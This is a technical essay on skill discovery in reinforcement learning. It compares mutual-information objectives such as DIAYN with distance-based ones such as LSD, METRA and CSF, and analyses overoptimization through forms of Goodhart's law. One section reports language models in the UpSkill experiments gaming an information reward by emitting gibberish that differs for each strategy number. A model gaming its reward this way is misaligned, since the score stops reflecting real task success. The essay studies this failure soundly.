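The four-move corridor has one skill for each of its five cells. Drawing these skills equally often gives a mutual information of 1.259 bits, compared with 1.433 at the free-prior optimum. If training moves the skill probabilities in a straight line from equal to optimal, the mutual information rises all the way, because it is a concave function of the prior. Meanwhile, the average distance that a randomly drawn skill travels falls from 2.0 cells to 1.21, and the entropy of the mean occupancy falls from 2.12 bits to 1.86. Both measures of exploration get worse from the first step, so this is not overoptimization as defined above.

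Suppose instead that the policies for all five labels initially stay at cell 0. In the first phase, the labels remain equally likely while four of the policies gradually learn to walk to their own cells. In the second phase, the program adjusts the prior as before.

| | Mutual information (bits) | Mean distance (cells) | Entropy of mean occupancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels stay at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
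| Four labels walk in half their episodes | 0.44 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| One skill per cell, equally likely | 1.26 | 2.0 | 2.12 |
| Halfway to the optimal prior | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.03 |
| Free-prior optimum | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.86 |

Mutual information rises throughout this path, while distance and entropy rise and then fall, as in a textbook Goodhart curve. The path ends at the same optimum as the first. Drop height doesn't distinguish the two paths, because it is 0.79 ÷ 4, or about 0.20, on both, where 4 cells is the greatest possible mean distance. Karwowski and colleagues could rely on drop height because their agents started from random behaviour, where optimizing a proxy at less than 90 degrees to the true reward almost always improves the true reward at first. A skill-learning agent might start anywhere, so one also has to check that the goal improved before it declined.

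The decline also depends on how the skills are used. In the second phase, the skills stay the same and only their probabilities change. The skills still cover all five cells, and an agent that picks the best one for each task still earns an average return of 0.70. The decline affects only an agent that draws skills at random.

DIAYN can't adjust the prior, but its optimum also has a lower average return than one skill per cell. With five equally likely labels, that optimum gives two labels to cell 0 and drops one of the long walks. A learner that improves its skills in small steps would probably never reach it. If the skill that walks to cell 3 starts to spend a little time in cell 0, an observer mistakes it for the skill that stays there, and the mutual information falls. Every other small change also lowers the mutual information, so one skill per cell is a local maximum. An agent stuck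 there has a training shortfall, but a stronger optimizer that could jump to the true maximum would make its skills worse.

### Which forms of Goodhart's law could apply

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so the highest scores tend to be partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone: tall players are better on average, but by less than their height suggests. With skills, this would mean that coverage improves less than mutual information does, but it wouldn't normally make coverage fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy as the goal plus an error, and find only a very weak effect when the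 errors are normally distributed. The goal starts to fall among the top scores when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes extreme errors much more common. With a fixed number of labels N, mutual information can't exceed log₂ N, so if the goal is also bounded, such extreme errors can't occur.

The corridor best fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extreme. Up to 1.26 bits of mutual information, the agent makes its skills easier to tell apart by sending them to different cells. It gains the last 0.17 bits by cutting back on long walks, whose early steps look alike.

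A causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. For a robot, exploration could be the common cause, since a robot that explores more covers more ground and finds more ways to make its skills distinct. Making the skills distinct by other means, such as holding different poses, would not make the robot cover more ground. In experiments, this failure would look much like the regressional form.

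The adversarial form requires an agent that deliberately manipulates its proxy, and a small network controlling a simulated robot can't do that because it has no representation of its designer's goal. The policy and the discriminator are trained to raise the same score, but they can't inflate it above the true mutual information, because on fresh episodes the score is a variational lower bound on that quantity.

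In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign outcome to the weak and strong ones. In the benign outcome, a higher score no longer predicts more of the goal among the highest-scoring options, but the goal still reaches its maximum. Four Rooms with 128 labels comes close to this if the goal is coverage, since every top-scoring skill set visits every reachable cell. These definitions compare options at each level of the proxy, regardless of the order in which training visits them, so they can't show whether a particular agent overoptimized.

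### Does longer training hurt?

The largest set of results on training length comes from *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (2021). Laskin, Yarats and colleagues trained eight methods without a task reward, saved the agents after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps, and then gave each agent 100,000 steps to learn a task. The twelve tasks were divided equally among a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm called Jaco. The results were grouped into 18 experiments by type of method, robot, and whether the agent received camera images or the state itself. In 9 of them, longer training without a reward did not improve the results or made them worse. *URLB* calls this potentially the biggest drawback of current methods.

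That finding covers all eight methods, only three of which use mutual information. DIAYN's individual scores are less dramatic. The table shows its average reward across tasks when it learned from images, with only the two lower targets included for Jaco.

| | No pretraining | 100,000 steps | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 119 | 138 | 133 | 140 | 147 |
| Four-legged robot | 224 | 221 | 225 | 254 | 266 |
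| Jaco arm | 23 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

None of the three rows rises and then falls. The walker and the four-legged robot ended with their highest scores. The arm did worse with pretraining than without it, and most of the drop had occurred by the first checkpoint. When the arm's agent received the state directly, it scored 117, 116 and 94 on three of the targets without pretraining. With DIAYN pretraining, it scored 44, 26 and 59 after 100,000 steps and 31, 11 and 19 after two million. Unless there was a brief improvement before the first checkpoint, DIAYN never helped on these tasks, and stopping earlier would only have reduced the harm.

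These scores also depend on how well the network learns the new task, and Laskin and colleagues suggest that better fine-tuning might remove some of the declines. They suspect that methods like DIAYN do badly on this benchmark because they have too few skills. DIAYN had 16 labels, and episodes did not end when the robot fell, so the easiest skills to tell apart may have been different ways of lying on the ground. If so, the problem is that many different sets of skills maximize the objective equally well, which would be true however long training lasted.

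*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) extended pretraining with another method to five million frames and found that results kept improving, especially up to four million. Performance dropped slightly between four and five million frames in two cases, one of which was APS, a mutual-information method, on the Jaco arm. A slight drop in one domain is weak evidence of overoptimization, particularly since the longer runs used the same settings as the shorter ones.

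In Park and colleagues' hurdle race, DIAYN's skills became less useful as training went on, which is closer to what the overoptimization explanation predicts. But performance was plotted against training time rather than mutual information. If the discriminator was deteriorating or the policy had become unstable, mutual information could have fallen along with performance, and that would not be overoptimization.

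### Does a higher bound hurt?

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report the variational bound next to a measure of usefulness. They took states from expert robots moving in various directions and at various speeds, and used the discriminator to find the label that best matched each state. They then ran the skill with that label and measured the squared error between its velocity and the expert's. A skill that only holds a pose would match a running expert badly.

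They also tried to improve training without changing the objective. After an episode, their method relabels it with the label that the discriminator assigns to the final state, so the policy can learn from attempts that ended up looking like a different skill. The results for Humanoid, a simulated human body, are as follows, with the bound in nats:

| Labels | Bound, DIAYN | Bound, with relabelling | Velocity error, DIAYN | Velocity error, with relabelling |
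|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.86 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 50 | −1.16 | 2.85 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 200 | −4.40 | 3.45 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | −8.91 | 3.40 | 0.33 | 1.57 |

With 10 or 20 labels, relabelling improved both the bound and the velocity error. With 50 or more, the bound rose much further but the error got worse, almost five times worse with 1,000 labels. The other two robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, don't follow this pattern, which resembles Goodhart's law. With 1,000 labels, relabelling reduced the error for both. Across all three robots and five label counts, relabelling raised the bound in 14 of 15 comparisons. The velocity error got worse in eight of those 14 and better in six, so a higher bound was almost no help in predicting whether the robot could match the expert's speed.

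As in Levy and colleagues' experiments, the negative bounds indicate a poor discriminator. Some of the improvement from −8.91 to 3.40 must therefore come from a better discriminator, and the skills may have become either less or more distinct.

Choi and colleagues also tested a smoother discriminator. They argue that a flexible network can easily learn to separate the nearly random behaviour of an untrained policy by drawing complicated boundaries between states that happen to have different labels. The reward then changes abruptly from state to state, which makes it hard for the policy to learn. Spectral normalization prevents this by limiting how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. In tests on a simulated point, it raised the share of correctly identified skills from 94% to 96% with 10 skills and from 91% to 96% with 20, but lowered it from 83% to 78% with 50.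 The smoother discriminator therefore mostly helped the agent maximize the same objective, which is better evidence for a training shortfall than for overoptimization.

Smoothing did not reliably make the robots' skills more useful either. With five-dimensional continuous labels, the two HalfCheetah agents with smoother discriminators reached nearly identical bounds, 5.86 and 5.80 nats, but had velocity errors of 0.60 and 1.35. Among the corresponding Ant agents, the one with the lowest bound, −18.5, had the smallest error.

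A similar mismatch had already appeared in image recognition. Some methods train a network to compress images while keeping as much information as possible, in the hope that the result will be useful for later tasks. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen et al., 2019) showed that maximizing a tighter bound on this information can produce worse representations. Scrambling an image one-to-one, like renaming states, keeps all its information even if the result is useless. A looser bound may favor useful representations because of its limitations, and tightening it would remove that help. The same could happen in skill learning, but the image results aren't direct evidence because, unlike skill-learning agents, image networks don't choose which data they see.

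None of these studies plots its goal against the true mutual information, so none can show that the goal fell as mutual information rose. With a few dozen discrete labels, a researcher could make this plot by saving the skills at several points in training and fitting a new discriminator to each set.

### Language models with numbered strategies

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models toward a clearly measurable goal, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ordinary training that rewards only correct answers tends to make the attempts alike, so a second attempt adds little. *UpSkill* puts a strategy number at the start of each prompt and rewards the model when its answer depends on that number.

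Distinct strategies can help even if they are no more accurate on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Two independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 0.75. If the model instead makes one attempt with a strategy that succeeds 90% of the time and one with a strategy that succeeds 10% of the time, the average is unchanged but the probability rises to 0.91. Shah and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in pass@k that grows with mutual information. They assume that the strategies together still produce the original model's distribution of answers, and that strategies with different answers also differ in how often they succeed. Answering in English and answering in Spanish would be easy to tell apart, but if both succeed half the time, pass@2 stays at 0.75.

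In a small test, the model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. Training on correctness alone gave a pass@5 of 79%. Adding the information reward with a weight of 0.5 raised this to 90%, and doubling the weight produced no further change. In a second set of experiments, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The table shows the results for a weaker and a stronger starting model, averaged over four training settings.

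| Weight on information | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, pass@5 | 84% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| Weaker model, pass@1 | 82% | 81% | 60% | 42% |
| Stronger model, pass@5 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Stronger model, pass@1 | 91% | 90% | 79% | 56% |

For the weaker model, pass@5 hardly changed, and its one-point rise is well within the differences between settings. For the stronger model, pass@5 fell from the smallest weight onward. Neither result is a clear Goodhart curve. Single-attempt accuracy fell sharply for both models, but a larger weight on information also makes correctness count for relatively less, so some loss is expected even with a good diversity measure.

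The main experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with five strategies. These are the pass@5 scores on 500 test problems:

| Rewards used | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distilled 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.0% | 90.4% | 70.4% |
| Correctness | 89.8% | 93.2% | 75.6% |
| Correctness and information | 93.0% | 94.0% | 60.6% |
| Information only | 91.2% | 91.2% | 62.0% |
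| Information only, with the penalty | 90.0% | 92.8% | 71.2% |

The information reward helped Qwen, made little difference to Llama once correctness was rewarded, and hurt the smallest model. In two runs that Shah and colleagues examined closely, over 60% of the total gain came during the short period when the model learned to maximize the information reward, so the proxy and the goal rose together in those runs.

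The later training looks more like overoptimization. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on information alone, performance often collapsed within 2,000 steps. The scores in the table come from the last versions saved before the collapse, at step 800 for Qwen and step 200 for Llama. In runs that also rewarded correctness, they found that a common cause of collapse was the model producing a different kind of gibberish for each strategy number, which made the number easy to identify but didn't solve the problem.

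The exact mutual information doesn't favor gibberish, however. With five strategies, its maximum is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and five fluent styles can reach that just as five kinds of nonsense can. One Qwen model learned to answer some problems in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. A preference for gibberish would have to come from how training estimates mutual information or from what is easy for the model to learn.

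The estimate is a plausible cause. It adds up a reward for every token (a word or word fragment). Each reward compares the token's probability under the current strategy with its average probability under all five. An exact calculation would give more weight to strategies that fit the answer so far. Weighting them equally lets the model earn rewards repeatedly for the same evidence. If each strategy repeats its own word ten times, whatever came before, the first word already identifies the strategy and the true mutual information is 1.61 nats, but the estimate is ten times that. In theory, the average of this estimate is never below the true value, whereas DIAYN's objective is a lower bound, so a model can keep raising the score long after its strategies are perfectly distinct.

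The reported measurements go far above the limit, and they don't predict accuracy. Over the last hundred training steps, a Qwen run had an average score of 8.05 nats and got 95.4% of answers right, while a Llama run with a score of 6.35 nats got 1.0% right.

Shah and colleagues suspect that the high learning rate and the missing penalty caused the collapses in the information-only runs. Some of the smallest model's runs with a high learning rate had similar trouble even when they rewarded only correctness, so general instability is part of the problem. The penalty prevented the smallest model's collapse and raised its pass@5 slightly above the original level. It works by keeping the strategies, taken together, close to the original model's answers, which rules out gibberish but still lets the strategies differ.

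## What happens when the objective is changed

Mutual information rewards skills for being easy to identify. Several newer methods instead reward skills for being far apart, and robots trained with them walk. If a robot starts walking when only the reward is changed, something about the old reward had kept it in place, but staying in place did not necessarily maximize that reward. The most informative comparisons keep the robot and the learning algorithm the same and change one term of the reward at a time.

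### A distance that keeps growing

Most of these methods use the Wasserstein distance, which also underlies the WSEP and PWSEP objectives of Yang and colleagues. In symbols, for two distributions p and q over states it is

$$W(p,q)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\,[d(X,Y)],$$

where X follows p, Y follows q, d is the distance between two states, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing X with Y. An equivalent form searches over functions instead of pairings:

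$$W(p,q)=\max_f\ \mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f]\quad\text{where}\quad |f(x)-f(y)|\le d(x,y)\ \text{for all } x,y.$$

The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. This form is practical because a neural network can approximate f.

In the earlier example, the robot has two equally likely skills, and in each it spends its time evenly over a strip of floor one metre wide. The maximum is the distance between the centres of the strips, reached when f is the position along the floor.

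| Distance between centres | Mutual information | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 bits | 0.5 m |
| 1 m | 1 bit | 1 m |
| 10 m | 1 bit | 10 m |
| 100 m | 1 bit | 100 m |

The KL divergence from one skill to the other doesn't grow with distance either, since it is already infinite at half a metre.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between p(s,z), the joint distribution of states and skill labels, and p(s)p(z), the distribution they would have if labels had no effect on states. A skill set can instead be trained to maximize the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions and requires a distance between labels as well as between states. Suppose two equally likely skills stand still at points d metres apart, and their labels are a distance c apart. The smallest shift that makes labels independent of places moves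 half the probability, either to the other point or to the other label, so the measure equals ½ min(c, d). If c is fixed, the measure levels off as d grows, just as mutual information does. Park and colleagues avoid this in METRA by scaling the distance between labels with the largest value of a learned function of the state, which can grow as the skills move apart.

### LSD: rewarding direction without a target

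The paper that reported the posing Ants also proposed a replacement, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD). Park and colleagues derive it from VIC with continuous labels. Let φ be a network that maps each state to a point in the space of labels, and let Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) be the displacement between the first and last states of an episode. If the discriminator predicts the label from Δ, the reward is, up to a constant,

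$$-\tfrac12\|z-\Delta\|^2=\Delta^\top z-\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2-\tfrac12\|z\|^2.$$

The inner product Δᵀz rewards the agent for moving in the direction of its label. The term −½‖Δ‖² penalizes long displacements in any direction, and the last term doesn't depend on what the agent does. LSD keeps only the inner product and adds a constraint:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|\le\|x-y\|\ \text{for all } x,y.$$

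The constraint caps the reward at ‖z‖ times the distance between the first and last states, so the robot has to travel farther to keep raising it. Without the constraint, φ could grow without limit while the robot stood still.

Suppose φ is the robot's position on the floor, and the label is one unit long and points east. With the penalty on long displacements, a robot that ends one unit east of its start scores 0.5, and one that ends ten units east scores −40. Shrinking φ to a tenth of its size would raise the second robot's score only to 0.5. LSD drops the penalty, so the scores are 1 and 10.

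LSD also needs labels that average to zero. Suppose there are four labels, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. An agent that ignores its label and always runs 100 units in the same direction can earn an average reward of 25, because φ can record the distance in its first coordinate. If the zeros are replaced with −1/3, the same behaviour earns 100 for one label and −33.3 for each of the other three, which averages to zero.

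To find out which parts of LSD matter, Park and colleagues tried every combination of three choices on Ant: how the reward compares φ with the label, whether it uses one state or the change between two, and whether the Lipschitz constraint applies. Floor coverage fell drastically when they removed any one of the plain inner product, the change in φ, or the constraint. This is why limiting the discriminator alone had helped DIAYN so little.

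The full LSD method sent Ant far from its starting point in almost every direction. On both Ant and Humanoid, it covered more floor than all the methods Park and colleagues compared it with, including versions of DIAYN and DADS that received only the robot's coordinates. LSD also improved with longer training in the hurdle race, where DIAYN and DADS got worse. With sixteen discrete labels, though, Ant still learned three static poses, along with five ways of travelling, six rotations and two flips. A static pose also moves the robot some distance from its initial state if distance includes joint angles.

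They also set goals for their simulated point that were up to eight times as far away as it could travel in a training episode, and allowed 100 steps to reach each one. The table shows the share of goals the point reached, by the maximum distance of the goals along each axis.

| | 10 units | 20 units | 40 units | 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DIAYN, coordinates only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
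| DIAYN | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

This test suits LSD because its labels represent directions, and the agent can pick a new one at every step. A DIAYN label represents a place, and places outside the training area have no reliable label. The results therefore depend on how easy it is to steer with the labels as well as on how far the skills travel.

### METRA: counting steps instead of metres

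LSD measures the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. For camera images that distance means little, since a change of lighting can alter every pixel without moving the robot. METRA uses temporal distance instead, the smallest number of steps in which the agent can get from one state to another. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad\|\phi(s)-\phi(s')\|\le 1\ \text{for adjacent } s,s'.$$

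Limiting the distance in φ between adjacent states is enough, because a state k steps away can then lie at most k units away. The sum collapses to φ(s_T) − φ(s_0), so the reward is the same as LSD's and only the constraint differs. Park and colleagues derive both from the Wasserstein dependency measure with three simplifications. They write f(s,z) as an inner product of a function of the state and a function of the label, count only the final state, and set the function of the label to the label itself.

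Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots. Ant and HalfCheetah received their joint angles and positions, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen arm received only 64-by-64-pixel images. They implemented the other skill-learning methods in the same code as METRA and trained each eight times. METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was also the only method to learn varied locomotion from images on the four-legged robot and the humanoid, where DIAYN, CIC and LSD failed. In five goal-reaching tasks, it beat DIAYN, LSD and LEXA, a method that trains one policy to explore and another to reach goals.

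LSD and METRA give the agent the same kind of reward at every step, but LSD fails on images. Frequent feedback alone therefore can't explain the difference between them; the distance also has to be meaningful.

### How much of METRA is mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success doesn't require a Wasserstein distance ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning). They begin with a lower bound on the information that a transition from s to s′ carries about the label. Writing δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

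$$I(S,S';Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\delta^\top z]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}[e^{\delta^\top z'}]\big],$$

where z′ is a label drawn at random. The first term is high when the change in φ matches the agent's own label, and the second lowers the score if the change would match random labels too. This is a contrastive bound.

If the labels are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the second term is approximately −‖δ‖²/(2d) when the change δ is small. METRA trains φ with the same first term and a penalty of −λ‖δ‖², adjusting the weight λ to enforce its constraint. The two objectives approximately agree when λ = 1/(2d). On Ant, where d is 2, the predicted slope is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23.

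The derivation assumes that METRA enforces its constraint only on average, so short steps in φ can offset long ones. METRA's actual penalty counts at most 0.001 of slack from any step within the limit. Zheng and colleagues ignore this cap because it is so small, but a small cap makes the constraint stricter, since short steps then offset almost nothing. Their experiment is better evidence than the derivation. When they replaced METRA's training objective for φ with the contrastive bound, coverage on Ant was as good as before.

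METRA's policy, however, does not maximize this bound, because the agent receives only the first term, δᵀz, as its reward. Zheng and colleagues call the missing second term an "anti-exploration term". With two-dimensional labels, the reward for a change of length 1 in exactly the right direction is 1 under METRA and 0.76 under the full bound. For a change of length 10, it would be 10 under METRA but only 2.06 under the full bound, where the reward eventually grows with the logarithm of the length.

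The constraint keeps most changes near length 1, where the missing term matters less, but the term may still affect how a legged robot learns. Under METRA, any step less than 90 degrees off course gets more reward than standing still, while under the full bound a step of length 1 must be within about 76 degrees to do so. A step forward followed by a step back cancels out under METRA, but under the full bound the pair gets 0.47 less than standing still, because the missing term penalizes both steps. A robot that swings its legs before it has learned to walk could therefore get more reward under the full bound by keeping still.

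Zheng and colleagues also describe METRA's reward as a bound on an information bottleneck, the difference between two amounts of information:

$$I(S,S';Z)-I\big(S,S';\phi(S')-\phi(S)\big).$$

φ is meant to keep what identifies the label and discard the rest. Taken literally, the formula does not work for robots with continuous states, because the change in φ is an exact function of the transition and the information subtracted is therefore normally infinite. The proof avoids this by substituting an entropy estimate and dropping constants, and the formula is best read as an intuition.

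### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF trains φ on the contrastive bound and gives the policy METRA's reward, which leaves out the bound's second term. A network predicts the whole future change in φ rather than a single future reward, and the inner product of this prediction with the label gives the value of an action.

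Over ten runs on each of six tasks, CSF's coverage was about the same as METRA's on four, much better on Robobin, where a robot arm handles objects, and worse on the four-legged robot. In tests of reaching a goal and staying there, CSF did better than METRA on Ant and somewhat worse on the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen arm.

They then put the second term back into the policy's reward on Ant, so that the agent maximized only the mutual-information bound, and CSF failed to discover skills.

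The bound holds for any function that scores how well a transition matches a label, so in another ablation Zheng and colleagues replaced δᵀz with three alternatives: a single network that takes both states together, and two functions based on distances in φ. Coverage on Ant collapsed with all three. If a high bound on mutual information were all that mattered, the more flexible network should have done about as well as δᵀz or better. Using δᵀz works well because it ties the label to a direction of change.

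### Two readings of the same result

Zheng and colleagues conclude that mutual information can still support strong skill-learning methods. Their evidence supports this well for φ, which trains successfully on an actual information bound. They also match METRA's performance without its constraint or adjustable penalty, which leaves fewer settings to tune.

The same ablation supports the opposite reading. The agent did not learn to travel when its reward was the full mutual-information bound, only when one term was left out. Even for φ, the plain bound did not give the best results. CSF multiplies the second term by five, which gives a looser but still valid lower bound, and coverage was worse when this factor was one or less. The improvement does not come from switching from single states to transitions either. If a robot holds a different pose for each of fifty skills, one state identifies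 the skill label as well as two successive states do, so I(S,S′;Z) is already at its maximum.

For the policy, the second reading fits the evidence better. But the ablation concerns a trained reward, not the exact optimum. Zheng and colleagues also measured only how much floor the agent covered, which can't distinguish between two explanations. If the agent trained with the full bound learned distinguishable poses, its optimum may be tied. If an observer couldn't tell its skills apart, the extra term caused a training shortfall.

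### What else changed

Comparisons between METRA and DIAYN are harder to interpret than this ablation, because they change several things at once.

Changing the objective also changes exploration. DIAYN can suffer from pessimistic exploration. METRA instead trains φ to increase as much as the constraint allows in the direction of each label. Just beyond the familiar area, φ will probably keep increasing in the same direction, so the agent is rewarded for going further. METRA could therefore succeed by fixing a training shortfall, even if DIAYN's exact optimum included skills that travel just as far.

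The pattern of rewards also changes. Both methods reward the agent at every step, but DIAYN's reward soon saturates, while METRA gives no reward for standing still and more reward for moving faster in the right direction. Even if posing and walking had the same mutual information, METRA's reward would better guide a robot that can't yet walk.

More exploration alone does not seem to be enough. Park and colleagues also tested methods that reward only novelty or uncertainty, and these failed to get the Ant robot to cover the floor. They attribute this to the methods trying to cover nearly endless combinations of joint angles and positions. These methods ran on different code from METRA, so the comparison is less controlled than the one with DIAYN.

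The labels also differed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, DIAYN had fifty discrete labels on every robot, while METRA had 2 to 24 label dimensions, depending on the task. The number of dimensions affected coverage for both CSF and METRA, though less for METRA.

To separate these effects, one could train a robot with METRA until it walks, then switch its reward to DIAYN's and fit a new discriminator. If the discriminator already identified the walking skills almost perfectly, the robot could gain little reward by abandoning walking, and DIAYN's usual static skills would come from the path that training takes. If the robot went back to posing while mutual information rose, the objective itself would favour the poses.

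### What a distance objective neglects

Distance objectives can also produce static skills, and the four-move corridor is small enough to show this exactly. The agent starts in cell 0, neighbouring cells may lie at most one unit apart in φ, and the labels are spread evenly over a circle. For any two opposite labels, the agent's maximum total reward is the extent of the five cells in φ along the line between those labels. Averaged over all labels, this extent is greatest when φ places the cells in order on a straight line, one unit apart. The agent then goes to cell 4 for half the labels and stays in cell 0 for the other half.

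| | METRA optimum | Free-prior mutual-information optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Where the skills stop | 0 and 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Mean distance travelled | 2.0 cells | 1.21 cells |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1.433 bits |
| Average return over five goal cells | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Worst-case cost of adapting | 3 bits | 1.433 bits |

The METRA agent travels farther on average and passes through every cell, but it never learns to stop in the middle. Any objective that rewards separation pulls skills towards the extremes, and WSEP wasted labels in the same corridor for a similar reason. A METRA agent can partly compensate by switching labels as it approaches a goal, but the mutual-information agent already has a skill for each destination.

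On robots, the neglected behaviours are often those that don't take the robot far from where it started. In the LSD experiments, φ had almost no correlation with Ant's joint angles, because the legs swing back and forth as the robot walks. With three to five label dimensions, Ant still learned mainly to walk, and several labels made it walk in the same direction.

METRA also treats distance as symmetric, although temporal distance need not be. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs fifty to climb back, φ can place the top and bottom at most one unit apart. Park and colleagues say this could be too restrictive where many actions are hard to reverse, and suggest using an asymmetric distance.

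### Who chooses the distance

A designer who uses LSD chooses the distance by deciding which variables to include and how to scale them. Joint angles have a limited range even after Park and colleagues' rescaling, while a robot can keep changing its position, so it can gain the most distance by changing position.

Temporal distance does not entirely remove this choice. It depends only on how the environment works, but the agent can measure it only between states it can tell apart. In the image-based experiments, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the robots could work out where they were. On a plain floor, two identical strides in different places could produce the same image, in which case φ could not separate them.

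Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* with a humanoid that has 69 action dimensions. Its state described the body in its own frame of reference and left out its location. After a full walking cycle, the humanoid returns to nearly the same pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is nearly zero and METRA gives it almost no reward for walking.

One possible repair is to add the robot's position, which makes walking visible. But position is unbounded, unlike the other variables, so the agent can earn its reward by moving in different directions, no matter how it moves. Another is to add a clock, which separates one stride from the next. Late in an episode, however, a small change of pose can then require a large jump in φ, which breaks the constraint and makes training unstable.

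### Taking structure from motions and games

Because of these problems, Rho and colleagues returned to DIAYN and used recorded human movement to add the structure it lacked. They first train an encoder on 20 reference motions, such as walking, running, sidestepping and punching, to map every frame of a motion to the same label, which is a direction on a sphere. The humanoid then trains with DIAYN's usual reward. For about 70% of the training, the label is the direction of a reference motion and a frozen copy of the encoder computes the reward, so the reward measures how closely the humanoid imitates that motion. For the rest, the label is a random direction and the encoder can keep learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original encoder.

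The humanoid learned to walk, run and punch, as well as variations such as sidestepping while turning, which wasn't in the recordings. With DIAYN alone, the same humanoid learned nothing recognizable. A reward of DIAYN's form is therefore compatible with dynamic skills if something else determines which states belong to each label. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the humanoid also started its episodes in poses from the recordings, and imitation episodes ended early if it strayed too far from the recorded motion.

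*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) replaces the recordings with competition. One policy chooses one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a second policy carries it out. The second policy receives the game's reward plus a small mutual-information reward.

The setup supports the paper's argument that mutual information only sorts behaviours that the game produces. In a sumo game between two Ants, the discriminator receives the robot's joint angles and velocities but not its location on the floor. Different poses would therefore have been enough for it to tell the skills apart. The Ants still learned to travel, turn and push, because these behaviours win matches.

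A vision-language model described a five-second video of each skill, and each method's score measured how much its descriptions differed in meaning. Videos with no recognizable purpose added nothing to the score. The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on Ant and on a humanoid, and 28% higher on a robot arm. Five people, two of them authors, steered the trained robots through mazes and a block-pushing task by choosing among the skills, and succeeded in at least 84% of attempts on each task.

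The game also limits which skills the robot learns. The researchers point out that a robot that learns to box is unlikely to learn to handle small objects. Some of the skills can also still be static. In their air-hockey game, most of the arm's skills move it to one part of the table and hold it there. The arm strikes the puck by switching quickly between these static skills.
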